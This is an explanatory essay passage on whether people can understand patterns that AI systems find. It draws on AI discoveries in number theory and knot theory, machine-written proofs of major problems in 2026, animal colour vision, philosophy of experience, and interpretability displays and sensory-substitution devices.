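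Number theorists look for clues to the rank by counting the pairs of x and y that satisfy the curve's equation when only remainders are compared. For the prime 5, they try every x and y from 0 to 4 and check whether the two sides of the equation leave the same remainder when divided by 5. In y² + y = x³ − x, the pair x = 4 and y = 0 makes the left side 0 and the right side 60. Both leave a remainder of 0, so this pair counts, as do 6 of the other 24. The discrepancy is the prime minus the number of pairs that count, or 5 − 7 = −2. Repeating this for many primes gives a list of discrepancies for each curve.

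He and colleagues used these lists to train a logistic regression, the kind of weighted sum that the pneumonia researchers chose. The training data covered 20,000 curves of each rank, and the model distinguished rank 0 from rank 1 with a precision of 0.96.

They then looked at why it worked. If a classifier can separate two groups of lists, the groups must differ somewhere, and a simple way to find the difference is to compare their averages. They took curves of similar complexity, split them into those of even rank and those of odd rank, and averaged the discrepancies at each prime. These are some of the averages from one small set:

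| Prime | Average for even ranks | Average for odd ranks |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 0.77 | −2.26 |
| 31 | −0.27 | −1.05 |
| 53 | −1.48 | 1.51 |
| 97 | 0.70 | −1.79 |

Both averages rise and fall in waves, roughly in opposite directions. This was surprising because curves of higher rank tend to have more solutions, which should keep the odd-rank average below zero. The waves have the same shape for more complex curves. When the researchers stretched the graphs to the same width, the peaks and crossing points lined up, even though no curve appeared in more than one graph. They named the pattern "murmurations" after the flocks of starlings that the graphs resemble.

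Nina Zubrilina then proved that murmurations occur in a family of modular forms, which are functions with a great deal of symmetry (Martin, 2025, *Variations on murmurations*). Every elliptic curve corresponds to a modular form, but most modular forms don't come from an elliptic curve. *Murmurations for elliptic curves ordered by height* (2025) explains that the proofs came first for modular forms because mathematicians have formulas for calculating averages over whole families of them.

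The original pattern is harder to explain. Alex Cowan derived a version for elliptic curves in *Murmurations and ratios conjectures* (2024), but he had to assume other unproved conjectures and put the curves in a different order. *Murmurations in Short Intervals for Elliptic Curves Ordered by Height* (November 2026) reported that nobody had yet proved an explicit formula for the waves in elliptic curves. Mathematicians can describe the pattern exactly and predict where its peaks will fall, but they can fully explain it only in related cases.

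Experts at a workshop remarked that people could have spotted murmurations in the data available in the 1950s. The pattern was hard to discover but is easy to show, like the best strategy in Brinkmann and colleagues' game. Much of the discovery also depended on what the researchers chose to average. More elaborate interpretability tools detected murmurations too, but He and colleagues found that quantities already familiar to number theorists dominated the tools' output.

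### A link between two descriptions of a knot

Alex Davies and colleagues at Google DeepMind, working with university mathematicians, had used a more direct method in 2021. Knot theorists can describe a knot by its geometry, such as the volume of the space around it, or by algebraic quantities such as its signature, a whole number calculated from a drawing of the knot. The team trained a network to predict the signature from geometric measurements. The network was right about 78% of the time, so the two descriptions had to be related.

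They then measured which inputs affected the prediction most, and found that a network trained on the top three alone did about as well. The mathematicians combined these three into a new quantity, the "natural slope", which is roughly twice the signature. Their first conjecture about how close the slope must be to twice the signature was false, but they corrected it and proved the new version.

Yang-Hui He considers that this narrowly fails his standard for an AI discovery, which requires a conjecture hard enough to keep other mathematicians busy. But it is a more complete example than murmurations of making a machine's pattern understandable, because people named the pattern, stated it exactly and found a proof they could follow.

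### Proofs written by machines in 2026

In the knot and elliptic curve studies, the machine found a pattern and people proved that it held. By 2026, AI systems were writing the proofs, and people could understand some of them fairly quickly. In May, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The model used methods from algebraic number theory that specialists in such problems did not usually use. The mathematician Will Sawin has since found a better proof. AlphaZero's chess moves similarly combined ideas that the grandmasters knew separately but had not thought of putting together.

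The Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, are a more complicated case. One of the Clay Mathematics Institute's seven $1 million Millennium Prize Problems is whether a smoothly moving fluid can ever reach infinite speed in these equations. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced a proof in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that the fluid can, if a smooth outside force acts on it. Thousands of copies of an unreleased model worked together to find the proof in 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and verify a Lean version.

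People can picture the solution as a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches out "like spaghetti", moving ever faster as it shrinks. But experts disagree about whether it solves the problem. The official wording allows an outside force, so Scientific American concluded that the problem is solved as written, but not as many experts imagine it. Lean can't settle this, because the experts agree that the statement is an official one but disagree about whether it was the right question.

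On November 20, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University published a 79-page paper claiming that a fluid can reach infinite speed with no outside force. If correct, the paper answers the objection. When Hindustan Times reported on it later that month, nobody outside the team had confirmed the result, and the team had not yet released a numerical certificate that the proof depends on. The Clay Institute has accepted neither solution. Its rules require publication, at least two years of scrutiny and broad acceptance by mathematicians, according to TVP World's *OpenAI claims AI solved a Millennium Prize math problem*.

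### The 722 manuscripts

On October 6, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts covering 372 groups of related results in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. An unreleased model wrote them after attempting about 4,000 problems. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that many but not all of the proofs came with Lean versions. A company representative said about half of the results had not been fully verified, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*.

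OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day. One contained a sign error, and the other two depended on the same faulty construction. The company also corrected 14 others. Yang-Hui He reports that after several weeks of study, mathematicians generally agree that the results range from work worthy of a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, to claims that are wrong.

AI-generated proofs can also be hard to read. A mathematician quoted in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) looked up the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it "straight into the bin". With a Lean proof, he could have checked whether the result was correct, but the proof would probably have been even harder to read. OpenAI says it will fund workshops on understanding the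 most important results.

### The Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines

In a second announcement, on November 20, Alpöge said that he had worked with Anthropic's Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. It concerns the zeros of the zeta function (the inputs for which it gives 0), which determine how far the number of primes below a given point can differ from a known estimate. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, all the zeros lie on a single line. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* notes that computers had already confirmed this for trillions of zeros, but there are infinitely many.

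Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean code, with a four-page note instead of an ordinary paper. He chose the approach, and Claude supplied key steps. In a footnote, he admitted that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his summary of them "might make zero sense".

The next day, independent mathematicians announced that several different checkers had accepted every step. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* concludes that the proof could be wrong only if all of these programs had bugs. The code might, however, prove something other than the hypothesis, and in late November Hindustan Times wrote that no outsider had yet reported ruling this out. Checking this should take much less work than reading the proof, because the hypothesis takes only a few lines to state. James Maynard, a number theorist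 at Oxford, said he was 98 or 99% certain that the proof was correct.

One person could read all of the code in about four years, at eight hours a day, if each line takes as long to read as ten words. Lean also requires many small steps that a mathematician would skip, so a version written for people might be much shorter. The Pythagorean triples proof, by contrast, consists almost entirely of cases, and nobody expects to find an idea by reading more of them.

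Mathematicians are also studying a 900-page draft proof of the hypothesis, which Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI. It has the opposite problem, because Masullo can presumably explain his reasoning but others still have to check whether it is correct.

### Truth and understanding as aims

For some purposes, mathematicians only need to know that the Riemann hypothesis is true. Many published theorems assume it, and a correct proof would prove them all, even if nobody understood that proof. Yang-Hui He welcomes the shift from trusting human referees to trusting Lean, because even the best journals have published papers that are wrong. He thinks mathematicians already trust a proof that Lean accepts at least as much as one that has passed the strictest review.

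Many mathematicians consider a proof they can check but not understand a poor substitute for what they were looking for. In a 1994 essay, William Thurston wrote that he thought the dispute over the four-colour theorem showed that people still wanted to understand the proof, and that it had little to do with doubts about whether the theorem was true. In March 2026, Terence Tao told an interviewer that mathematicians prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expect a solution to need a new kind of mathematics, or a new connection between distant areas. Checking a proof with software such as Lean can confirm that it is correct without showing mathematicians what the new mathematics is.

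The October release made this disagreement more bitter. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that more than two dozen Fields medallists had already signed an open letter warning that the rush to solve problems threatened the purpose of mathematics. The Association for Human Mathematics then urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI and called for a return to science centred on human understanding. Yet Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said that one of the results, a weaker theorem about the zeta function, would have won a human author "an instant Fields Medal".

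These positions are partly compatible, because people can use a verified theorem while they are still trying to understand its proof. But they can't learn from the theorem alone whether the same argument works elsewhere, such as for the functions that number theorists attach to elliptic curves. To find that out, someone has to know which steps of the proof depend on special features of the zeta function.

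A formal proof is at least easier to experiment with than a printed one. A mathematician can remove an assumption or replace a long passage with a shorter one, and Lean will show which later steps no longer work. Interpretability researchers do something similar when they alter a network's activations, but their results are rarely as definite.

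## Animal colour vision and the argument from perceptual limits

Mathematicians can at least see every symbol of a proof that is too long for them to read. Other patterns lie in signals that people cannot perceive at all. Many birds see ultraviolet light, for example, and no description of it will enable a person to see it too. This suggests an argument that some patterns found by AI systems must stay beyond us:

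- Some animals can see a difference between lights that look identical to people.
- No explanation can make a person see that difference, because the human eye lacks the receptor for it.
- An AI system may also respond to differences that people have no means of perceiving.
- People could therefore never understand the patterns it builds on those differences, however good the explanation.

Biologists have good evidence for the first claim. Whether the conclusion follows depends on what exactly a missing receptor prevents.

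### How an eye reduces light to a few numbers

Most light is a mixture of wavelengths, and its spectrum is the amount of each. People see wavelengths from about 400 nanometres (violet) to 700 (deep red), and ultraviolet lies just below that range. A receptor cell absorbs some wavelengths more strongly than others, but its response is a single number, a weighted sum like the tomato score. It can respond equally to a dim light at a wavelength it absorbs well and a bright light at one it absorbs poorly. An animal therefore normally needs at least two types of receptor to see colour, and its nervous system has to compare their responses.

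Suppose light came in only three bands (short, medium and long) and an animal had two types of receptor. The first weights the bands (2, 1, 0), and the second weights them (0, 1, 2). Light A has one unit each of short and long wavelengths, or (1, 0, 1). Light B has two units of medium, or (0, 2, 0). The first receptor's response to light A is 2 × 1 + 1 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 2, and its response to light B is 2 × 0 + 1 × 2 + 0 × 0 = 2. The second receptor also gives 2 for both.

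| Receptor weights | Response to light A | Response to light B |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| (0, 1, 2) | 2 | 2 |
| (1, 0, 1) | 2 | 0 |

Lights A and B are metamers, physically different lights that produce identical receptor responses. The animal's brain cannot tell them apart because it receives the same two numbers from each. A third type of receptor, with weights (1, 0, 1), would respond with 2 to light A and 0 to light B, so an animal that had it could see the difference.

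People have three types of cone, the receptors for colour. James Clerk Maxwell showed in the nineteenth century that two lights look the same to a person when they have the same effect on all three types (Zaidi, Marshall and colleagues, 2014, *Evolution of neural computations*). *Parallels between Shrimp and Human Color Vision*, by Zaidi and Conway, gives the example of yellow, which can be a single wavelength in a rainbow or a mixture of red and green light on a television.

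The three cone responses leave out most of the information in a spectrum. If we divide the visible range into 30 bands of 10 nanometres, there are 27 independent ways to change a light without changing the three responses, as long as no band falls below zero. A fourth type of receptor would reduce this to 26. Animals with an extra receptor can therefore see some differences that people miss, but they also have metamers.

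### Hummingbirds and ultraviolet mixtures

Most birds that are active by day have a fourth type of cone, which responds to ultraviolet or violet light. They should be able to distinguish red light from a mixture of red and ultraviolet, which a person sees as red. In *Wild hummingbirds discriminate nonspectral colors*, Stoddard, Eyster and colleagues (2020) tested this on wild broad-tailed hummingbirds in the Colorado mountains.

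They built two lamps that could mix ultraviolet, blue, green and red light in different proportions. One stood beside a saucer of sugar water and the other, a metre away, beside a saucer of plain water. An observer recorded which saucer each bird visited first. After every trial the researchers swapped the positions of the two lamps, each with its saucer, so the birds had to rely on colour rather than location. Over three summers they recorded more than 6,000 visits in 19 experiments.

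Some of the visitors were new to the lamps, so the researchers used a statistical model to estimate how often experienced birds chose correctly. Guessing would give a score of 0.5. The birds scored 0.79 when telling red from green, and an average of 0.83 in the 13 experiments on ultraviolet mixtures and purple. When both lamps showed the same colour, the score was 0.58, so the birds probably weren't smelling the sugar or following one another.

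The birds could also distinguish two mixtures of the same colours. In one pair, both lights combined ultraviolet and green, but ultraviolet-sensitive cones supplied about 33% of the estimated response to one light and 59% to the other. The green-sensitive cones would have responded about equally to both. Stoddard and colleagues doubt that these birds judge ultraviolet by its brightness alone, so they think the birds probably compared the signals from the two types of cone.

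It is less certain which receptors the birds used. A genetic study of a different hummingbird species did not find the gene for the usual ultraviolet pigment. Zueva, Tsytsarev and colleagues (2026) warn in *Beyond SWS1 Cones* that a bird's response to ultraviolet doesn't identify the receptor behind it. For example, pigments for other colours also absorb a little ultraviolet, and oil droplets in some cones might convert it into visible light. But the argument from animal vision depends only on the behaviour, and the birds clearly distinguished lights that look the same colour to people.

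The experiments also don't show what the mixtures look like to a hummingbird. Stoddard and colleagues write that they "cannot say" whether the bird sees ultraviolet and green together as two colours at once, as a listener can hear two notes in a chord, or as an entirely new colour.

### Mantis shrimps and their twelve receptor types

Mantis shrimps are crustaceans that hunt on coral reefs, and many species have 12 types of colour receptor, covering deep ultraviolet to far red. In 2014, Hanne Thoen, Justin Marshall and colleagues at the University of Queensland reported that the animals are surprisingly bad at telling colours apart. If their brains compared the signals from all 12 types, they could in theory distinguish a huge number of lights that look the same to people.

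*The Mantis Shrimp Sees Like A Satellite* (Yong, 2014) describes how Thoen tested how well mantis shrimps tell colours apart. She showed each animal the ends of two optical fibres, each a different colour, and it got food if it attacked the right one. She then made the other colour more similar to the rewarded one until the animal could no longer tell them apart. According to Popular Science's *Mantis Shrimp Vision Is Not As Mindblowing As You’ve Been Told*, she trained between four and seven animals and used ten colours.

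The mantis shrimps needed a difference of 15 to 25 nanometres, depending on the part of the spectrum. *Behavioural evidence of spectral opponent processing in the visual system* (Wang and Marshall, 2025) compares this range with published results for other species.

| Animal | Types of colour receptor | Smallest difference it can detect (nanometres) |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 3 | 1 to 8 |
| Swallowtail butterfly | up to 8 | under 1 to 15 |
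| Goldfish | 4 | 3 to 20 |
| Honeybee | 3 | 5 to 20 |
| Mantis shrimp | 12 | 15 to 25 |

The team proposed that mantis shrimps don't compare their receptors' responses as other animals do. Suppose two overlapping receptors respond to one light with 60 and 40, and to a slightly different light with 57 and 43. An animal that compares the responses gets a ratio of 1.5 for the first light and about 1.33 for the second, so it can tell the lights apart. Vision scientists call this comparison opponent processing. An animal that only registers which receptor responds more strongly gets the same result for both lights. This method sorts light into bins, one for each receptor, and the mantis shrimp's 12 bins are too few for fine distinctions.

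Binning would suit a hunter with a small brain and a very fast strike, because it needs little calculation and so could let the animal recognise a colour quickly. Marshall compared it to a look-up table, but he told Yong that the team did not fully understand what the animals were doing.

Other researchers doubted that binning could fully explain mantis shrimp colour vision. Daniel Osorio of the University of Sussex pointed out in Science News' *Mantis shrimp’s bizarre visual system may save brainpower* that an animal relying on it should fail to recognise a colour when the lighting changes. Streets, England and Marshall (2022), in *Colour vision in stomatopod crustaceans*, tested another prediction, that an animal that never compares its receptors' signals should confuse pale colours with greys, because both excite the 12 receptors in similar patterns. But the mantis shrimps learned to distinguish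 pale red, orange, green and blue from grey.

Streets and colleagues also found that the animals' colour vision seemed to get worse in captivity. After ten weeks under artificial light, the animals no longer chose the right colour more often than chance. The researchers suspect that captivity explains why mantis shrimps in a 1996 study confused pale blue with grey. Laboratory conditions may also have made the animals in the 2014 study perform worse than they would in the wild.

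Wang and Marshall tested Osorio's point directly. They trained mantis shrimps to take a coloured cable tie holding food and to ignore two grey ones, then covered the tank with a filter of the same colour as the food tie. Under green light, a grey tie also reflects mostly green, so an animal that only sorted light into bins should confuse it with the green tie. The animals chose correctly in 76% of trials under green light and 74% under red, compared with 33% expected from guessing. Under blue light they chose correctly in 40%, which could have been chance. Wang and Marshall suggest that blue and grey looked too similar in that light, or that the animals avoid blue food because blue is a mating signal.

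They conclude that mantis shrimps use both methods. Four rows of the eye each cover part of the spectrum, and the animal may compare two receptor types within each row while using the overall pattern to put colours into categories. But only 20 of the 69 animals they trained performed reliably enough to be included, and nobody has traced the comparison in the animal's nerve cells.

People may also use something like binning, but at a later stage. Zaidi and colleagues point out that macaque monkeys, whose colour vision is very similar to ours, have brain cells that respond to narrow ranges of colour, much like mantis shrimp receptors. The researchers simulated 279 of these cells and identified 45 test colours fairly accurately by choosing the colour that the most active cell responds to most strongly. A monkey has millions of such cells. With enough processing, three types of cone can therefore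 support finer colour distinctions than the mantis shrimp's 12 types of receptor, whose signals are processed very little.

So having more channels does not guarantee finer distinctions. But the 2014 test doesn't show that people see everything a mantis shrimp sees. It used one narrow band of light at a time, and an animal that does poorly on this task might still distinguish some mixtures that look identical to people. A writer at cogsci.nl proposed testing mixtures for this reason. An artificial neural network with a hundred sensors may also use them to draw only a few crude distinctions, so researchers have to test which differences it responds to instead of counting its inputs.

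### What a spectrometer can replace

Stoddard and colleagues could not see the ultraviolet light from their own lamps, so they measured it with a spectrometer, an instrument that records how much light there is at each wavelength. In the three-band example, a spectrometer would read (1, 0, 1) for light A and (0, 2, 0) for light B. A person with only the first two receptors could use these readings to say exactly how the lights differ, although she couldn't see the difference. She could also work out whether an animal with the third receptor could tell any other pair of lights apart. She could therefore locate the pattern, predict it, describe it and apply it to new cases.

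Biologists do this routinely. *Hummingbird plumage color diversity exceeds the known gamut of all other birds* describes the throat feathers of one species as having a single strong reflectance peak at 419 nanometres, at the violet edge of human vision. Another species' throat feathers have peaks at 420 and 656 nanometres, a combination of violet and red that is rare among birds.

Stoddard and colleagues also calculated how 965 feather colours and 2,350 plant colours would affect a hummingbird's cones. They were looking for colours like purple, which no single wavelength can produce because it excites our blue and red cones but not the green ones between them. They estimated that about 30% of the feather colours and 35% of the plant colours are of this kind for hummingbirds, compared with 7% and 19% for people.

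These calculations depend on how sensitive each cone is to each wavelength, which researchers know for only a few bird species. They also don't fully predict how different two colours look to a bird. In the field experiments, hummingbirds did better with pairs of ultraviolet and green mixtures that were further apart in the calculated colour space, but there was no clear trend for mixtures of ultraviolet and red. Researchers could correct such errors by taking more measurements, which they can do without having an extra receptor in their own eyes.

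The argument from animal vision therefore fails, because a limit on what people can see isn't necessarily a limit on what they can understand. A person who lacks a receptor can't tell certain lights apart by eye, but she can still learn how they differ. She will be slower than the bird, because she has to measure flowers one at a time while it can compare a whole meadow at a glance. A false-colour display could reduce that disadvantage.

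### What may still be missing

Even with a perfect spectrometer, a person might not know what ultraviolet looks like to a hummingbird. Thomas Nagel's 1974 essay "What Is It Like to Be a Bat?" is the classic statement of this problem. Nagel held that a creature is conscious if there is something it is like to be it. Bats navigate by the echoes of their calls, and we could study this in complete detail without learning what it is like for the bat. If we imagine flying at dusk and hanging upside down in an attic, we only imagine what it would be like for us to behave as bats do.

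Nagel argued that creatures with very different senses can all grasp a physical fact, such as the frequency of a call, but that only a creature with a similar point of view can grasp the facts about another's experience. He concluded that nobody yet understands how experience could be physical, not that it is non-physical. He also thought that people might find objective ways to describe the structure of an experience, even to someone who could not have it, although the description would leave something out. A spectrometer and a map of colour space are useful for this kind of description.

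The philosopher Frank Jackson made a stronger claim in his 1982 paper "Epiphenomenal Qualia". He imagined a man, Fred, who sees two colours where everyone else sees only red. Fred sorts ripe tomatoes into two piles, and if someone mixes them up while he is blindfolded, he can sort them into the same piles again once the blindfold is off. Jackson argued that we could learn everything about Fred's eyes and brain without knowing what his extra colour is like.

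Jackson's better-known example is Mary, a scientist who has lived all her life in a black-and-white room. She learns every physical fact about colour vision from books and a black-and-white television. Jackson thought it obvious that she would learn something when she first saw a colour. He reasoned that since she already knew all the physical facts, there must be facts that a physical description leaves out.

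Daniel Dennett replied that we underestimate how much Mary would know. He imagined her captors showing her a blue banana as her first coloured object. Mary recognises the trick immediately because she knows how yellow and blue would each affect her nervous system and can tell which effect she is having. This reply relies on a strong assumption about Mary's abilities, since knowing what a brain state is and recognising it in oneself seem to be different skills.

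David Lewis, building on an idea of Laurence Nemirow's, argued that Mary gains the ability to recognise, remember and imagine colours but learns no new fact. Similarly, someone who has read every book about cycling still has to learn to ride. Brian Loar and others argued that she gets a new way of thinking about a property she already knew under its scientific description. Jackson later gave up his argument.

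These philosophers disagree about whether experience is physical, but this hardly affects whether people can understand a pattern. On all these views, Mary could measure the tomatoes in Fred's two piles, find out which wavelengths separate them, and sort a new batch with an instrument. If Jackson was right, the fact she lacked would be about Fred's experience rather than about the tomatoes.

The language models that Huh and colleagues studied recovered part of the structure of human colour vision from text alone. People should be able to do the same for the colour vision of birds.

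### Where the comparison with machines misleads

The three obstacles that can keep people from grasping a machine's pattern are a missing sense, a missing concept and too much complexity. The comparison with colour vision best fits the first, when a model works on signals that people cannot perceive, as in the tomato network with an ultraviolet sensor. Even then, the network can process ultraviolet light only after a sensor has turned it into numbers, as a spectrometer would, and anyone can read those numbers.

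Researchers can also examine the inside of a network far more easily than the inside of an animal. Stoddard and colleagues needed three summers to show that hummingbirds distinguish certain lights, and they still had to estimate how the birds' cones responded. A researcher with access to a model can read its activations directly, so she needs no extra receptor to observe its internal states.

Overcoming the limits of the eye may do little to help people understand the patterns an AI system uses. Image classifiers, for example, use non-robust features that people don't notice. A computer can subtract an altered picture from the original and list exactly which pixels differ and by how much, but people still disagree about what the network is responding to.

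Measuring a spectrum is enough to explain how a bird tells two colours apart because we know what each number means. The reading at 370 nanometres is the amount of light at that wavelength, and one extra weighted sum of the readings may account for all the colour differences that the bird sees and we don't. The numbers in a model's activations aren't labelled in this way. A model may also combine thousands of them, and the combination may matter in some contexts but not others. In most of the hard cases, then, people lack the right concept or the pattern is too complex for them to follow, and colour vision is a poor guide to either problem.

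Networks also discard information, so they do not always see more than people do, although the comparison gives that impression. Jenelle Feather and colleagues demonstrated this in 2023 by constructing metamers for networks. They altered images and sounds until the activations in one part of a network matched those for a natural example. Many of the results were unrecognisable to people, although the network treated them as equivalent to the natural example. People can therefore perceive differences that a network misses. And just as a mantis shrimp seems to make little use of some of the information from its receptors, a network's activations may contain differences that its later layers ignore, and these unused differences are not machine-only concepts.

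Nagel's problem would arise for machines only if they had experiences. If a network has none, a complete account of what it represents and how it uses those representations leaves nothing out. If it does have experiences, people might never know what they are like, but they could still study the patterns the network has found, as biologists study the colours hummingbirds see. It would be harder to describe those patterns in a way that a person can follow.

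## Showing unseen patterns through existing senses and added ones

A spectrometer turns ultraviolet light into numbers that anyone can study, but reading them is slow. A display can turn the same measurements into something a person can see, hear or feel, and take in many at once. Scientists have also tried giving animals and people signals their bodies do not normally receive, by adding a receptor to the eye or by aiming a laser at single cells.

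### False colour and the animal-view camera

In a false-colour image, visible colours stand for measurements of something else, such as temperature on a weather map. Vasas, Lowell and colleagues (2024) used this technique to film what an animal's eye detects in *Recording animal-view videos of the natural world using a novel camera system*. A mirror inside their device sends ultraviolet light to one camera and visible light to another, so the device records ultraviolet, blue, green and red at once. Software uses the four readings to estimate how strongly each of the animal's receptors would respond. Earlier systems changed filters between shots, so they worked only on still subjects.

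A honeybee has receptors for ultraviolet, blue and green light, which the software shows on screen as blue, green and red. The petals of a black-eyed Susan look yellow all over to people. In the bee version, the outer parts are magenta because they reflect both ultraviolet (shown as blue) and light that excites the green receptor (shown as red). The inner parts reflect no ultraviolet, so they appear red. This lets a person see the markings that help bees find the nectar.

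In steady sunlight, the camera's estimates accounted for 96 to 99% of the variation in receptor responses that the team calculated from spectrometer readings, and under a laboratory lamp they accounted for 93 to 97%. The method works because most natural materials reflect light in fairly regular ways, so four readings are enough to predict the rest. The estimates could be wrong for an unusual material, and Vasas and colleagues say that the method can't replace a camera that records the whole spectrum.

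Daniel Hanley, a member of the team, told Nautilus that the false colours are "just an abstraction" and that the videos show only what happens at the receptors. The animal's brain then processes that information further, so the magenta is not the colour a bee sees. But viewers can still use the video to find out where the markings are, or when a butterfly's wing flashes ultraviolet.

### More dimensions than a picture can hold

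A screen can show each of a bee's three receptor responses as one of its three colours. Many birds have four types of cone, so a display of their vision has to lose some information. Suppose it adds the ultraviolet and blue responses to set the amount of blue on the screen. A feather with ultraviolet and blue responses of 3 and 1 would get a blue of 4, and so would a feather with responses of 1 and 3. If their other responses were equal, the feathers would become metamers on the screen, looking identical to a person although a bird could tell them apart.

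A designer can choose which distinctions to lose. For birds, Vasas and colleagues base the screen colours on the differences between receptor responses. Those differences stay the same when all four responses rise by the same amount, so such a scheme loses overall brightness but keeps colour distinctions. But no scheme in which the screen colour changes smoothly with the responses can give every combination of four responses its own combination of three screen values.

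The problem is much worse for a neural network's activations. In a space of 1,000 dimensions, 1,001 points can all be the same distance from one another, but on a flat page at most three can. A flat map of those 1,001 points has to put some closer together than others, and a viewer may mistake the resulting clusters for patterns in the network. An interactive display can help by letting her change the axes or return to the original examples, but she still sees only part of the space at a time and has to remember the rest.

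### Interfaces as things to think with

Shan Carter and Michael Nielsen argued in a 2017 essay, "Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence", that such displays could present results and also give people new elements of thought, which they can go on using in their heads. Someone who has used maps for years, for instance, may picture a town from above without looking at one. Carter and Nielsen were more interested in interfaces of this kind than in computers as oracles that answer questions, which is how people often treat them.

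Their main example was a tool for designing typefaces. A network had learned to describe each typeface with a short list of numbers. Subtracting the average list for ordinary typefaces from the average list for bold ones gives a direction for boldness, like the direction for ripeness in the tomato network. The tool turned this direction into a control, so a user could make any typeface bolder and watch every letter change. By experimenting, she might pick up design principles that the network had learned, without being taught them.

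Two years later, Carter and colleagues at Google and OpenAI published the activation atlas, an early attempt to show the inside of a vision network on one map. They ran a million photographs through the network and recorded one activation from each. An algorithm arranged the activations on a plane, with similar ones close together. They then divided the plane into squares, averaged the activations in each square, and generated an artificial picture that would produce that average. Viewers could zoom in and see pictures of fur, water or wheels blend into one another.

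The atlas also helped its makers predict mistakes. It suggested that the network used noodles to tell a wok from a frying pan, and pasting noodles into a picture of a frying pan could change the network's answer to "wok". Adding a baseball to the corner of a picture could change its answer from "grey whale" to "great white shark". These predictions were about new cases, but experts made them and chose which to publish, so they don't show how much an ordinary user would learn from the atlas.

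In more recent tests by Colin and colleagues, people felt most confident about the model whose features they located worst. They saw only static displays, so the result does not count directly against interactive ones, but it does mean that users' own reports are weak evidence that an interface has taught them anything. To test Carter and Nielsen's idea, researchers would have to take the interface away and check whether people who had used it could still predict what the network does better than people who had studied the same examples without it.

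### Camera images through the skin and the ears

A display for blind people has to use a sense other than sight. Delivering the information of one sense through another is called sensory substitution. In 1969, the neuroscientist Paul Bach-y-Rita and colleagues reported on a dental chair with a 20-by-20 grid of vibrating points in its back. A camera controlled the points, so a bright shape in front of the camera became a vibrating shape on the sitter's back. After several hours of practice, blind users could recognise simple shapes and then familiar objects.

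Users who aimed the camera themselves came to describe objects as being out in front of them, while those who sat passively felt only a pattern on their skin. Later versions replaced the chair with a small grid of electrodes on the tongue.

Peter Meijer's vOICe system, which he described in 1992, turns pictures into sound. It scans each picture from left to right in about a second, playing higher points as higher notes and brighter points as louder ones. A line that climbs from the bottom left to the top right sounds like a rising tone. In a 2012 study, Ella Striem-Amit and colleagues gave people who were blind from birth or early childhood several dozen hours of training with the system, then tested their visual acuity using the letter E turned in different directions. Some scored above the World Health Organization's acuity threshold for blindness.

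That result is striking for people who had never seen a letter with their eyes. But each letter was a clear shape on a plain background, and the users had time to scan it repeatedly. A busy street contains far more detail than one second of sound can carry, and the sound also competes with traffic and voices. Any display that reduces many dimensions to a few loses information, but here people also need the receiving sense for other things.

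### A belt that points north

Sensory substitution uses one sense to supply information that most people already get through another. Peter König's group at the University of Osnabrück tried adding information that people do not get at all. Their belt has a ring of small motors, and the one nearest north vibrates. If the wearer turns right, the vibration moves around to the left.

In the group's first study, published in 2005, four people wore the belt for six weeks. All four could use the signal, but only two reported a marked change in how they experienced space. The result was suggestive at most, because there were so few people and no way to check such reports.

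In a 2023 study by Vincent Schmidt, König and colleagues, 27 people trained with the belt in daily life for six weeks, then wore it to explore a virtual town for two and a half hours over five sessions. Another 26 people explored the town without a belt or any training. Afterwards, the belt wearers pointed more accurately to north and to buildings they could not see, so they had learned more about the town's layout. Because the comparison group had also missed six weeks of practice at finding their way, the study cannot separate the effect of the belt's signal from the effect of paying more attention to directions.

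### Did perception change, or only inference?

Philosophers and psychologists disagree about what a belt wearer experiences after long training. She might feel a buzz on her left hip and conclude that north is on her left, or she might sense where north is without noticing the buzz.

Kevin O'Regan and Alva Noë proposed in 2001 that an experience is visual because of how the input changes as we move. An object's image, for example, grows as we walk towards it and disappears when we turn away. On this view, if vibrations on the back follow the same laws and the user has mastered those laws, she is seeing in an important sense. The difference between users who moved the camera and those who did not fits this idea well.

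Ned Block replied that a user can perceive the layout of a room by touch while her experience is still tactile. Ophelia Deroy and Malika Auvray (2012) compared sensory substitution with reading. A fluent reader understands the marks on a page without having to work out their meaning, but she has not acquired a new sense, and she can look at the marks again whenever she likes.

Brain studies haven't settled whether people using these devices have tactile or visual experiences. Ron Kupers and colleagues trained blind people with the tongue device and then stimulated their visual cortex with magnetic pulses. Some of them felt tingling on the tongue. Training had connected touch to the part of the brain that normally handles sight, but the experience was still tactile. Reports of more visual experiences often come from blindfolded sighted people or people who lost their sight late, who may be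 imagining what the object looks like.

Whether a wearer senses direction or infers it matters more for the theory of perception than for legibility. Either way, a wearer who can point to a building behind three others has used the signal in a new case. The main practical difference is speed. Working out the meaning of each vibration is slow and leaves little attention for anything else, like reading a foreign language with a dictionary.

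### Mice and monkeys with an added pigment

A belt or a camera sends information through a sense that already carries other signals. Biologists have also added a new type of receptor to the eye, which gives the brain an input it has never processed.

Mice have only two cone pigments. The 2003 paper *Genetically engineered mice with an additional class of cone photoreceptors* describes replacing the mouse's green pigment gene with the human red pigment gene. UC Santa Barbara explained that the gene is on the X chromosome, and random silencing of one X chromosome in each cell means that a female with one copy of each gene has some cones with the mouse pigment and others with the human one.

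In 2007, the researchers reported that such mice could use the difference. The mice earned a drop of soya milk by picking an orange panel over two bluish-green ones. According to Live Science, they needed 10,000 trials to learn this, but then chose correctly 80% of the time. Ordinary mice stayed at one in three, the rate expected from guessing.

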